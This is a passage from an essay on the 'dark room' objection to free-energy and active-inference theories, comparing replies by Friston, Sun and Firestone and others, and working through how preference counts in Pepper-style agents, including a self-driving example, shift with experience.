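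Preference counts are frequencies of this kind, apart from the starting counts. But every outcome is equally surprising to an agent with flat counts, so it has no reason to choose the dark room until it has spent some time there. If the world outside has ten equally common views, the agent will prefer darkness to any of them once it has spent more than one step in eleven in the dark. The Pepper agents that watched grey walls came close to this.

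Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. A creature that expects a stimulating environment will be surprised by a dark room and leave it. Evolution or development must have given it this expectation. Cave-dwelling animals have different expectations, so they stay. Friston acknowledges that the argument is a tautology and compares it to explaining a creature's existence by its adaptive fitness.

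Other papers give similar replies. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* appeals to the situations a human phenotype expects to be in, and adds that a bat might expect different ones. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows that the relevant beliefs may come from experience as well as natural selection.

Sun and Firestone argue that explanations of this kind are either false or trivially true. We could explain any behaviour by saying that people predict they will behave that way. They compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised for explaining nothing. They also quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict their growing hunger without being moved to eat.

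Van de Cruys and colleagues respond that useful predictions are optimistic. An animal in a famine still expects adequate blood sugar, and this expectation drives it to look for food. Some of these expectations are innate, while others come from repeated actions or from other people. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on curiosity instead. Expected free energy rewards information, so an agent has reason to leave the room even if leaving increases its surprise in the short term.

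Sun and Firestone reply that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what someone wants, so the theory still depends on desires. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat to meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay there either. They also doubt that curiosity explains enough, since people reread favourite poems that can teach them little, and terminally ill people take trips they have always wanted to take.

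These replies differ in how much they can help an agent that starts without preferences:

| Why the agent would leave | Does this work from flat preferences? |
|---|---|
| It has an innate expectation of living elsewhere | No, because it has no such expectation |
| It has learned to expect other surroundings | Only if it has spent enough time elsewhere |
| It has adopted expectations from others | Only if someone provides examples |
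| It can gain information outside | Yes, until it has little left to learn |

The charge of triviality is weaker against these agents than against a theory of the human mind, because researchers can write down an agent's starting counts and settings before a run and calculate what it should do. They can't explain its behaviour afterwards by adding a prediction that fits.

A designer could also give an agent something like an innate preference by making its starting counts unequal. With counts of 20 for light and 1 for darkness, the agent prefers light by 3.00 nats, and 19 steps in the dark with the door stuck would make it indifferent. With counts of 2,000 and 100, the preference is equally strong at first but takes 1,900 steps in the dark to cancel. The ratio of the counts sets the strength of the preference, and at a given ratio, larger counts take more experience to cancel. The replies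 based on innate expectations apply to such an agent, but only because the designer has decided what it should prefer.

### What the designer gives up

In the Pepper paper, Sajid and colleagues describe the absence of rewards as both an advantage and a limitation. Without a reward function, the designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They therefore advise against using Pepper where people need to control an agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles. In such settings, they say, a Pepper agent would have to form precise preferences under supervision.

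They also concluded that agents need a rich set of categories to develop distinct strategies, especially in changing environments. If an agent has a poor model of the world, its preferences might not match what it observes. The designer's remaining choices also affect the agent's preferences in ways that are hard to predict.

Supervision would not be enough if the agent kept counting afterwards. Suppose a vehicle completes 1,000 steps of supervised driving, 700 of them moving, 300 stopped and none in a collision. If each outcome starts with a count of 1, the vehicle now prefers moving to a collision by 6.55 nats. The supervisor then leaves, the vehicle crashes, and it records "collision" for 100 steps while it waits for a tow truck. Its preference for moving over a collision falls to 1.94 nats, because the rule adds a count for each step recorded as a collision, just as it does for any other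 outcome.

The designer could prevent this by switching off the counting when supervision ends. From then on, the vehicle would have a fixed C, like an agent whose preferences someone had written by hand.
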